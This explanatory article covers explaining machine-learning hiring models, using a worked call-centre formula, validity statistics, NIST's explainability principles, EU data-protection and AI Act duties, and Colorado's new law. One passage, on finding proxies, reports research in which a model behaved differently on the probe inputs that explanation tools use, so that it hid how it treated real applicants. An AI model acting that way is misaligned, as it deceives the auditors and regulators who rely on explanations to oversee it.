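# Explaining machine-learning decisions in hiring: requirements, methods and the cost in accuracy

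## How hiring models work and what it means to explain one

Personnel selection is how an employer decides which applicants to hire. It is one of the oldest research areas in applied psychology. *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* (Liem, Langer and colleagues, 2018) quotes a psychologist who called it the "Supreme Problem" in 1917. For most of the time since, employers used tests, interviews and some fixed rule for adding up the results. They now also use statistical and machine-learning models, which derive the rule from data about earlier applicants or employees. Some of these models work on résumés, written answers and video recordings as well as test scores. Explaining such a model means giving someone a correct account of how it turns information about an applicant into a score.

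### From the job to a score

A sound selection procedure starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and the knowledge and abilities they need to do it. Suppose a company has 100 call-centre jobs to fill and 1,000 applicants. The company learns from its job analysis that agents spend most of the day looking up accounts while they talk, and that the hardest calls come from customers who are already angry. It therefore picks three predictors, the pieces of information about an applicant that its model will use. In the work sample (W), the applicant handles a simulated call. In the structured interview (I), every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewers rate the answers on one scale. A questionnaire measures conscientiousness (C), the personality trait of being orderly and dependable. The job analysis helps show that the selection procedure is job-related,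 meaning that it measures or predicts something the job requires.

Psychologists distinguish samples of the work itself from signs of an underlying trait. The simulated call provides a sample, and the questionnaire provides signs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) find in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that samples, and other measures built for a particular job, predict performance better on average than general measures of ability or personality. They add that work samples generally don't suit entry-level jobs whose skills the employer teaches after hiring. The call centre's simulation therefore could not require knowledge of the company's own products and software.

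The criterion is the outcome the model should predict, which here is a supervisor's rating of performance. Another possible criterion is whether the person stays a year, and a model built to predict that might rank the same applicants quite differently. Explaining a model cannot fix a badly chosen criterion. If supervisors overrate talkative agents, a model that predicts their ratings well will favour talkative applicants.

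To build the model, the company collects predictor scores and supervisor ratings for people it has already hired, and a statistical procedure searches for the combination of predictors that comes closest to the ratings. Suppose the result is

predicted performance = 0.25W + 0.20I + 0.10C

with all three predictors standardised, so that 0 is the average among applicants and 1 lies one standard deviation above it. Predicted performance is on the same kind of scale. One applicant did well on the simulated call (W = 0.8), gave a rather weak interview (I = -0.5) and is slightly more conscientious than average (C = 0.2). The score is

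(0.25 × 0.8) + (0.20 × -0.5) + (0.10 × 0.2) = 0.20 - 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12

and those three terms are its explanation. Nothing else went into it.

The company also needs a cut-off, the score below which it hires nobody. With 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants, the cut-off is the hundredth-best score. If the three predictors are uncorrelated and follow a normal curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10²), about 0.34, and the cut-off is near 0.43. The applicant who scored 0.12 would rank roughly 360th. With the other two results unchanged, that applicant would have needed an interview rating of about 1.05 to reach the cut-off. A procedure like this can also have adverse impact, which means it selects one demographic group at a substantially lower rate than another, whether or not anyone intends it.

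### How well the score predicts

Validity is how well scores predict the criterion, usually given as their correlation, r. This is 0 when performance does not tend to rise with the score and 1 when it rises in a perfect straight line. Liem and colleagues describe two ways of measuring validity. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some and later records how they perform. In a concurrent study, it collects test scores and performance ratings from current employees at the same time, which is quicker, though people who already have the job may not approach a test as applicants do.

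Many common hiring tools have a validity near 0.30. *Communicating Criterion-Related Validity Using Expectancy Charts* (Cucina, Berger and Busciglio, 2017) shows what such a number means in practice by dividing people into five equal groups by test score and calculating what share of each group would be among the top fifth of performers. If a test had no validity, that share would be 20% in every group.

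| Validity | Lowest-scoring fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 9.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 33.1% |
| 0.50 | 4.2% | 10.2% | 16.7% | 25.4% | 43.6% |

At a correlation of 0.30, people in the highest-scoring group are more than three times as likely as people in the lowest to become top performers, but two thirds of the highest group do not. Of the call centre's 1,000 applicants, 200 would perform in the top fifth. Under the same assumptions (normal curves and a straight-line relation), a company that hired the 100 best scorers would get about 37 of those 200 and reject the other 163. Hiring 100 applicants at random would bring in about 20 of them. Of any two applicants, the one with the higher score would be the better performer about 60% of the time.

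Whether this correlation seems large depends on how it is presented and what it is compared with. Squaring r gives 0.09, which means the score accounts for 9% of the variation in performance, and that sounds small. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* recommends more direct displays because the squared figure does little to help lay readers. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) calls an r of 0.30 "large" for psychology. The format can also change a reader's opinion of a test. In an experiment in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics* (2018), 172 American adults read about the validity of the ACT, a college entrance test. Those who saw percentages or a chart found the information easier to understand than those who saw r or its square, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations, and they judged the test more useful. The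 experiment measured how well people felt they understood the information, not how well they actually understood it.

Published validities also need care. Sackett and colleagues put the average at 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The standard estimate for work samples had been 0.54 since 1998. Several such estimates fell because earlier reviews had corrected them too much. People who already hold a job can show a narrower range of test scores than applicants do, which lowers the correlation. Reviewers took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study, although about 80% of the studies had tested current employees and most of those needed little correction. A vendor that still quotes the old figures is probably promising too much. Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews,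 it would be below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten.

The call-centre weights are illustrative and do not come from these averages. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the score would have a validity of about 0.34, so the percentages for 0.30 show roughly how it would perform.

An employer that checks validity on its own staff will often have too few people to learn much beyond the overall correlation between scores and performance. Cucina and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 151 people each, with a true validity of 0.26. In 87.4% of the studies, the share of top performers did not rise steadily from one score group to the next, although it did in the simulated population. In one sample, the middle group had the largest share of top performers, and a manager who saw only that result might well decide to hire average scorers. A flexible model could learn the same accidental pattern,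 and an accurate explanation of that model would then describe noise.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The call-centre formula is an interpretable model because a person can see from the formula itself how each predictor changes the score. Anyone with the three weights and a calculator can reproduce every result. An opaque model is too complex for a person to follow from predictors to score. A large tree ensemble, for instance, averages the output of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the predictors. A person can follow one tree, but nobody can trace hundreds of them together to work out how a better interview would have changed the score.

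Opaque models are usually explained post hoc, meaning that a second method produces an account of the output after the model is built. SHAP, probably the best known of these methods, divides a score among the predictors. Its output for our applicant might look identical to the explanation above: work sample +0.20, interview -0.10, conscientiousness +0.02. But unlike the formula's numbers, which are the calculation itself, SHAP's numbers summarize a different and much longer calculation, so someone has to check how faithful the summary is.

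An explanation can cover a whole model or a single score. The three weights explain the whole model. They show that a given improvement on the work sample raises the score more than the same improvement in the interview, and they apply to all 1,000 applicants. The terms 0.20, -0.10 and 0.02 explain one person's score. In a weighted sum, these terms are found by multiplying each weight by the person's value on that predictor. In an opaque model, an explanation of the whole model may not explain a single score, because the effect of an interview rating can depend on the other predictors and so differ between two people with the same rating. The statement "the interview is the second most important factor" may then be true of the model on average but wrong for the applicant who asked for an explanation.

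An explanation of an applicant's score depends on whom the applicant is compared with, even when the score is a weighted sum. The terms above use the average applicant, and by that comparison the work sample was a strength. Under the earlier assumptions, however, the average person hired would have a work-sample result of about 1.3, well above this applicant's 0.8. The applicant fell short of the average person hired on all three predictors, most of all on the interview. Both explanations are correct, but a rejected applicant would probably find the second more useful and might reasonably feel misled by the first.

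Disclosure also differs from explanation. A notice that the company "uses AI to assess applications" does not explain an applicant's score, and a longer notice that lists the three predictors still omits how the model combines them. Some legal duties require notice, and others require reasons. Explaining a decision does not justify it. A model that added 0.10 for a particular postcode would be fully interpretable, but the employer would still have to show how the postcode relates to answering calls.

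With a validity around 0.30, even a complete explanation of a model's prediction leaves most of the differences in people's later performance unexplained, and choosing a different model does not remove this limit. An employer can tell a candidate that their interview rating lowered their score, but the model does not support the much stronger claim that they would have been poor at the job.

### Who wants an explanation

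Applicants mostly ask why their own score was low, whether somebody made a mistake, and what they could do about it. The last question is easier to answer for some predictors than for others. Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve on work samples and job knowledge tests through study and practice more readily than they can change their personality or cognitive ability. An employer can therefore advise an applicant to practise handling a complaint while searching for an account, whereas telling them to be more conscientious gives them little to act on.

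Recruiters and hiring managers have to decide how far to rely on a score and when to overrule it. Liem and colleagues observe that these users are not computer scientists, and that the inner workings of a commercial product may be a business secret. Hiring managers also often pass over well-validated methods for unvalidated ones that seem easier to use or leave them more control. An explanation that shows recruiters why two candidates scored differently may help counter this preference, but it may also give them a pretext for setting aside any score they dislike.

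The validation psychologist, who must show that the procedure predicts performance, cares less about any single applicant. They want to know which predictors drive the scores across the whole pool, whether the job analysis supports them, and whether the model has picked up something irrelevant that happened to correlate with good ratings among past employees. In the United States, the profession's reference document is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) issued the fifth edition in 2018.

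A regulator or court usually gets involved later, after a complaint or during an audit, and asks whether the employer acted lawfully. Answering can require an account of one decision, or evidence of the whole procedure's validity, job-relatedness and selection rates for different groups. The three terms that satisfy an applicant would do very little to answer that question, and a technical validation report would be of no use to most applicants.

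Employers would have to give up accuracy to comply with the law if regulators required interpretable models and those models predicted worse than opaque ones. Writers on hiring models often assume both, but neither is obvious. A regulator might accept a post-hoc explanation, or might ask for evidence of validity without any account of how the model works. An opaque model can beat a weighted sum only if job performance depends on the predictors in some way that a weighted sum misses and the employer has enough data to find it.

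## Why NIST and professional guidelines ask for reasons

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute and does not regulate employers. Its researchers began studying explanation because the field had no settled way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. The paper covers AI in general, so applying the principles to hiring takes some interpretation.

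### The four principles in a call centre

The principle called *explanation* requires only that a system deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it. Process includes documentation and information about the data the developers used, so a validation report counts as well as a message to an applicant. The call centre would not meet this requirement if its software kept only the final figure of 0.12, with no record of the terms or of how the model works. Phillips and colleagues deliberately set no standard of quality for this principle, so a false or unreadable account would still meet it.

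An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended audience understands it. The validation psychologist would understand "work sample +0.20, interview -0.10, conscientiousness +0.02", but most applicants who received that line in a rejection email would not, because few know what a standardised score is. The email could say instead that the interview rating was below average, and that a rating achieved by about one in seven applicants would have been enough. Showing people more of a model does not always help. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output more accurately when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them.

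Unlike these two principles, *explanation accuracy* requires the explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced its output. Suppose the rejection email attributes the decision to the applicant's conscientiousness, because the template's writer assumed that a personality questionnaire must matter a great deal. The applicant would understand the email, but it would be inaccurate, because conscientiousness added 0.02 to the score and the interview lowered it. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself was right. The three terms explain the score of 0.12 exactly, even if this applicant would have become an excellent agent. An accurate explanation can also be short. "Mainly your interview" leaves out most of the formula, but the principle allows this when the audience needs no more detail.

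A system stays within its *knowledge limits* if it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. Phillips and colleagues give the example of software that identifies birds, which should not name a species when a picture shows an apple or a bird too blurred to identify. The call centre would fail this principle if it used its formula on applicants for an accounting job, because the formula wasn't designed for that job. It would also fail if its software scored a simulated call whose recording broke off after a minute like any other call, because the fragment may be too short to score with enough confidence.

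Confident predictions are harder to require in hiring than in identifying birds. With a validity of about 0.34, an applicant whose predicted performance is 0.12 could plausibly end up anywhere from about -1.7 to +2.0, which covers most of the range of performance. A system that scored only the people whose performance it could predict confidently would score nobody. An employer can sensibly set a threshold for the inputs, such as by repeating an interview when the raters disagree widely, but the principle helps little with the prediction itself. Phillips and colleagues also found little research on how to evaluate knowledge limits, so a buyer should ask any vendor that claims to respect them how it tested that claim.

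The usual alternative to a model is a manager's judgement, and managers would often fail these tests too. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own decisions and concluded that the explanations are largely unreliable. In studies of "choice blindness", people who misremembered their choices gave reasons for choices they had never made. A manager who writes "lacked energy" on a form may sincerely believe it and still be wrong about why they rejected the candidate. This does not excuse an opaque model, but a company that switches to unaided judgement so that it can give reasons may get reasons that sound better and are less accurate.

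### What NIST leaves open

The four principles do not require employers to use interpretable models. Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may need no explanation, and they offer the principles as a proposal and a guide for research, so an employer can ignore them without breaking a rule. The principles cover both interpretable models, which Phillips and colleagues call "self-interpretable", and post-hoc methods such as SHAP. An opaque model could in theory satisfy all four if its post-hoc explanations were faithful enough.

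Phillips and colleagues report a disagreement over whether interpretable models predict less accurately, and they leave it unsettled. Some authors say there is a trade-off. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that in many cases an interpretable model loses no accuracy. She recommends that people avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model does as well. This would put a heavy burden of proof on many hiring vendors, but the NIST researchers cite her recommendation without adopting it.

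They also warn that explanations carry risks. Explanations can expose a developer's intellectual property, and several together may reveal what a single one would not. A single explanation is enough to reveal a weight in a model as simple as the call centre's, because an applicant who knows that a work-sample result of 0.8 contributed 0.20 can divide 0.20 by 0.8. The company may not mind applicants learning that the simulated call matters most, since practising for it also prepares them for the job. It might mind more about the questionnaire, because an applicant who knows that conscientious answers raise the score can simply give them. An inaccurate explanation does harm when someone relies on it. For example, a recruiter who wrongly believes that a poor interview lowered a candidate's score may overrule the score, when the cause was a poor result on the simulated call.

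On 26 January 2023, NIST followed with a broader guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, for voluntary use by organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. It adds that transparency can answer what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why, and what the decision means to the user. In the rejected applicant's case, a model scored the application below the cut-off. The weights and the three terms show how the model reached that score. The score means that the model predicts slightly better performance than the average applicant's,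 which put this person about 360th in the queue for 100 jobs.

Interpretability in NIST's sense concerns whether a person can understand what an output means, whereas an interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read. A vendor could truthfully call an opaque model interpretable under NIST's definition if its reports made clear to recruiters what the scores meant and why a candidate got a particular one. A buyer who wants a readable model should therefore ask for one explicitly. NIST acknowledges that an organisation might have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, and asks only that it make the choice openly and justifiably, with the context in mind. NIST also treats validity and reliability as the base for every other characteristic of trustworthy AI, so a model that fails to predict job performance would not count as trustworthy, however well it is explained.

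NIST is now revising the framework. According to the notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Explainability is not listed, but anyone who writes these definitions into a contract should specify version 1.0. The framework's title may also change. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that a White House order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

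The Partnership on Employment and Accessible Technology collaborated with NIST to develop a related framework specifically for hiring. Digital Government Hub's *AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework* describes it as voluntary guidance on using hiring technology in ways that include people with disabilities. The framework has ten focus areas based on NIST's risk framework, with separate guidance for human-resources, legal and accessibility staff and for job seekers. Disability makes the timing of an explanation important. An applicant with a stammer needs to know before the simulated call whether the software scores speaking speed, because an explanation that arrives with the rejection comes too late for them to ask for another arrangement.

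### The older demand for job-relatedness

Employers had to justify their selection procedures long before they used machine learning. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines*. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explains that two different sets of federal guidelines existed at the time, and the agencies wanted a single position on discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under the Guidelines, an employer is expected to justify the procedure, and a good validity study can do so without explaining any one applicant's score. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Statement of purpose* for the Guidelines does not require a validity study if the procedure has no adverse impact, although the agencies encourage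 everyone to use valid procedures.

*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) treats the Guidelines and SIOP's *Principles* as the two foundational authorities on personnel selection. The *Principles* are guidance from a professional society and do not have the force of law. Campion identifies job-relatedness and reliable scoring as perhaps the most basic requirements in such guidelines. An employer can check reliability without understanding the model, for example by scoring the same recording twice and comparing the results. An employer can show job-relatedness in two common ways, only one of which requires knowing what the model scores.

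Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for content validity studies*, an employer can use content validity to support a hiring procedure to the extent that the procedure is a representative sample of what the job involves. The simulated call is a good candidate because it reproduces what agents do for most of the day. If software scores the recording instead of a trained rater, the call is still a sample of the work, but the score might reflect how well the applicant calmed the customer, or it might reflect an accent or a cheap microphone. Until the company knows which, it cannot claim that the score represents the job. Campion writes that this kind of validation "requires knowing what the ML is measuring".

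An employer can in principle show criterion-related validity for a model that nobody understands. The company could send a vendor recordings of 300 current agents and correlate the scores it gets back with supervisors' ratings. If r came out at 0.30, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably consistent with the data, would run from about 0.19 to 0.40. That is decent evidence that the scores predict the ratings, whatever the scores measure. With only 60 agents, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.51, and the software might be close to useless. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies* therefore tell employers to determine first whether a meaningful study is feasible, including how many people it would need. A small employer may find that a study is not feasible and would then have to rely on content validity or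 on evidence from elsewhere. Either way, it needs to know what the model measures, if only to judge whether another company's results apply to its own jobs.

A good correlation also goes out of date. If the model mostly rewards agents who search quickly in the company's current software, and the company replaces that software, someone who knows what the model rewards will see the problem immediately. Knowing only that r was 0.30, they would have to wait for another study. The correlation also can't reveal a bad criterion, because a model that has learned the supervisors' biases will look more valid as a result.

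Campion argues that machine learning is not a black box. The employer decides what information goes in, can inspect the variables that most models extract and the weight each one gets, and can obtain descriptions of the scored features even from neural networks. Control over the inputs is an advantage over a human interviewer, who cannot avoid noticing a candidate's appearance. The argument about neural networks is weaker, because a description of what a network scores is a post-hoc explanation, and someone has to check its accuracy before it can support a claim of content validity. Campion insists that employers find out what their models measure, but concedes that published studies do not always report this in terms a layperson could interpret.

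The Guidelines may not last. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, as NT Lakis notes in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The professional case for validation does not depend on these changes, because an employer with no evidence that its scores relate to the job has no good reason to use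 them.

### Which purposes need an interpretable model

Employers, applicants and regulators want explanations mainly to prove job-relatedness, find errors and proxies, contest decisions and assign responsibility. None of these purposes strictly requires an interpretable model, though finding errors and proxies comes close to requiring one.

To prove job-relatedness, the company needs either a sound correlation or a sound account of what the model scores. An interpretable model provides that account most directly. If an opaque model used only the work sample, the interview and the questionnaire, the company would already know what its inputs measured, but it would still have to show that the model used them sensibly, for example that a better simulated call never lowered the score. The company has much more to establish if the software scores raw recordings or text, because the model itself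 determines which features of the answer count.

A proxy is a predictor that stands in for something the employer does not mean to use, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. If a formula adds 0.10 for certain postcodes, anybody who reads it will notice. With an opaque model, somebody usually has to suspect postcodes first and then test them by changing the postcode on otherwise identical applications. A post-hoc explanation might reveal the problem, but a dishonest developer can prevent that. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a model gave different outputs on the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools use, which hid how it treated real cases. This is the best argument for a model that people can read. However, the formula would show the weight on the interview but not that interviewers had marked people down for their accents. To find that out, the company needs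 data on how different groups score.

An applicant who contests a rejection needs to know what information the company used, whether it was correct and what would have changed the result. If the interview rating of -0.5 belonged to somebody else, the company could enter the right rating and score the application again, whatever kind of model it has. Phillips and colleagues cite Wachter and others, who argue that it is enough to tell people the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, which need not reveal the model's inner workings. That would help most applicants who suspect a mistake, but not someone who objects to the rule itself, for example because they think a personality questionnaire should not count at all. That applicant needs to know at least that the questionnaire counts, and preferably how much.

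Assigning responsibility depends mostly on records. NIST considers transparency a precondition of accountability, and its definition covers design decisions, training data, and who made the decisions about deployment and use. At the call centre, people chose supervisor ratings as the criterion, set the cut-off, and approved the model for use on real applicants. Even an easily read formula does not identify them. An opaque model can still make it harder to work out whether a bad score came from the vendor's training or the employer's data, so their contract should specify who has to investigate.

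## What the law requires employers to explain

A rejected applicant's right to an explanation depends mostly on where the job is. If a call centre in Vienna used software to reject everyone who scored below a cut-off, a rejected applicant could ask how the company had reached that result and would be entitled to an intelligible answer. In Denver, from January 2027, the company would have to send a written explanation without being asked. In most other American states, no law entitles the applicant to reasons, and they might learn how the model worked only by suing.

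### Data protection in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed employers' use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

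Under Article 15, an applicant can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the employer must normally provide it within a month. The regulation does not define that phrase, but two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have partly clarified it. Both cases were about credit, but the Court's reasoning applies fairly directly to hiring.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated their score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when an employer has a recruiter approve whatever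 list the software produces. It probably does not apply if the recruiter reads the applications and often departs from the ranking. SCHUFA was responsible in its own right for the data it scored, but many hiring vendors process data on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer would normally owe the explanation, so it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to help.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested it might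 be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The call centre could tell the applicant how much better their interview would have had to be. An employer with an opaque model can produce the same kind of explanation by changing the interview rating and rerunning the model. The ruling therefore allows post-hoc explanations, but not plausible ones that misdescribe what the model did. In NIST's terms, the explanation must be both meaningful and accurate.

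The ruling also limits what companies can keep secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An employer therefore cannot refuse an applicant's request just by citing a vendor's confidentiality clause. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, so employers may need to check its current wording.

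### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, these are usually the vendor and the employer.

Under Article 13, the vendor must make the system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe any technical features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and overrule it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign competent people to this oversight and to tell applicants that it is using the system.

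Under Article 86, the employer must clearly explain to the applicant, on request, what role the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. This right covers decisions based on the system's output that significantly affect the applicant in a way the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated. If a recruiter weighed the score of 0.12 together with a reference and then rejected the applicant, GDPR Article 22 might not apply, but Article 86 probably would. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

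An opaque model could meet all these requirements. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, which suggests that the legislators did not expect every high-risk model to be readable without them. An employer can also state the main elements of a decision without publishing the model's weights, though it needs some reason to believe that it has identified those elements correctly.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it will not apply until the same date. Until then, an applicant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR.

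### Colorado's statute

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, the earlier law would have required employers to carry out impact assessments, run risk-management programmes and adopt safeguards against discrimination. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies mainly on notices, correction of data and human review. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

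The law covers technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output to help make a decision about someone. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that this definition is much broader than AI and includes tools that employers used long before the current AI boom. It covers the call centre's weighted sum just as it would cover a tree ensemble. The law exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. A manager who calculated the three terms in a spreadsheet and then studied the results might qualify for this exemption, but a lawyer could argue that fitting the weights to past ratings was machine learning.

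Littler also reads the law as excluding applicants who live outside Colorado, but the statute's definition of a consumer is less clear. It includes job applicants who are Colorado residents and any individual whom a business in Colorado is evaluating for access to an opportunity in the state. Someone who lives in Wyoming and applies for a job in Denver seems to fit the second description, so a careful employer would send them the same notices.

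The duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The employer must give notice before using the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also tell the applicant how to correct data, request a human review, and find out the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

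An applicant can have factual errors corrected, but the employer need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the call centre had entered somebody else's interview rating under this applicant's name, that would presumably be a factual error. If the applicant thought the interviewers had been too harsh, the rating would probably be an opinion, and the applicant could only ask for a human review.

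The statute does not require employers to give reasons for the rejection. The closest requirement is that the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but this need not include the source code, the model's weights or other trade secrets. The vendor must give the employer instructions for human review and whatever else the employer reasonably needs for the notice. A vendor of an opaque model could use a post-hoc method such as SHAP to supply the principal factors.

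### Colorado's rules

The legislature instructed the Attorney General to write detailed rules. A first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and required much more than the statute. Employers would have to give the specific "principal reason(s)" for a rejection. Citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough, but citing the employer's internal standards would not. Employers would also have to disclose any score they had relied on and the personal data behind it, and identify any inference they had made about the applicant.

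Under another clause in the draft, an employer would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the tool had influenced the decision. At the call centre, the main reason would be the interview. If the model were opaque, the draft would have allowed the company to use a post-hoc explanation, but the company would have needed some evidence that the explanation was accurate. An employer could not have used a tool whose vendor could offer no reasons at all. The department revised and renumbered the rules in the following months, so an employer should check whether the adopted text includes this clause before signing a contract that relies on it.

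The adopted rules make it hard for an employer to argue that a score played no part in a decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the Attorney General adopted them on 19 November. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision. In the rules' example, the presumption applies to a hiring manager who looks at work samples and interviews every candidate, because the manager also sees each candidate's AI score.

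That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. The evidence should show that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had enough time to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a different conclusion. It also helps if the employer has made decisions that went against the tool. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list has no such evidence. Staney, who writes for recruiters, doubts that many teams could produce it today, because they have measured how fast recruiters decide but never how they reach their decisions. The presumption determines only whether the law applies, not whether anyone discriminated.

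An applicant who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. If they ask for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the power to change the decision and who considers the primary evidence without using AI or defaulting to the tool's output. At the call centre, that would mean listening to the simulated call again. If one in twenty of 900 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took an hour, the company would need 45 hours, which seems manageable for a firm hiring 100 people. The statute requires reviews only where they are "commercially reasonable", and a firm that hired one person from the same pool might argue that they were not.

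Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. He must normally give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before he sues, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This cure provision lapses in 2030. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they can still bring discrimination claims under other laws. The statute also voids contract terms between vendors and employers that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other.

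Colorado is not currently enforcing its replacement law. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court in *xAI v. Weiser* barred the state from enforcing that law while the case was pending. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension carried over to the replacement. Staney writes that the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. The law's start date is still 1 January 2027. A company that waits for the ruling before it prepares could have two weeks to write its notices, train its reviewers and get the necessary information from its vendors.

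### The objections to Colorado's approach

Business groups think the law covers too many tools. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, pointed out that a tool counts in Colorado if it is more than a minimal factor in a decision, whereas California's privacy rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Crenshaw (2026) made the most detailed case, for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that the October draft treated correlation as causation, because it presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. The presumption would also cover a careful reviewer who reached the same answer independently, and this would happen more often with a more accurate tool.

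Crenshaw is right that agreement alone proves very little. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, no longer includes agreement in the test, and it counts disagreement as evidence for the employer. But the employer still has to prove that its judgement was independent, and sometimes neither side can know whether a score influenced the decision. A manager who sees a score of 0.12 before an interview may listen less generously without noticing it. The simplest way for an employer to protect an independent judgement is to withhold the score until the manager has recorded a view.

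The Chamber also objected to disclosing scores, because applicants could use them to work out the model's logic. That is a realistic worry for a very simple model. Three call-centre applicants who pooled their scores and their standardised results on the three predictors could usually solve for all three weights. The risk is much lower for the companies with most to hide, those using large tree ensembles, because it would take a great many applicants to reconstruct such a model even roughly.

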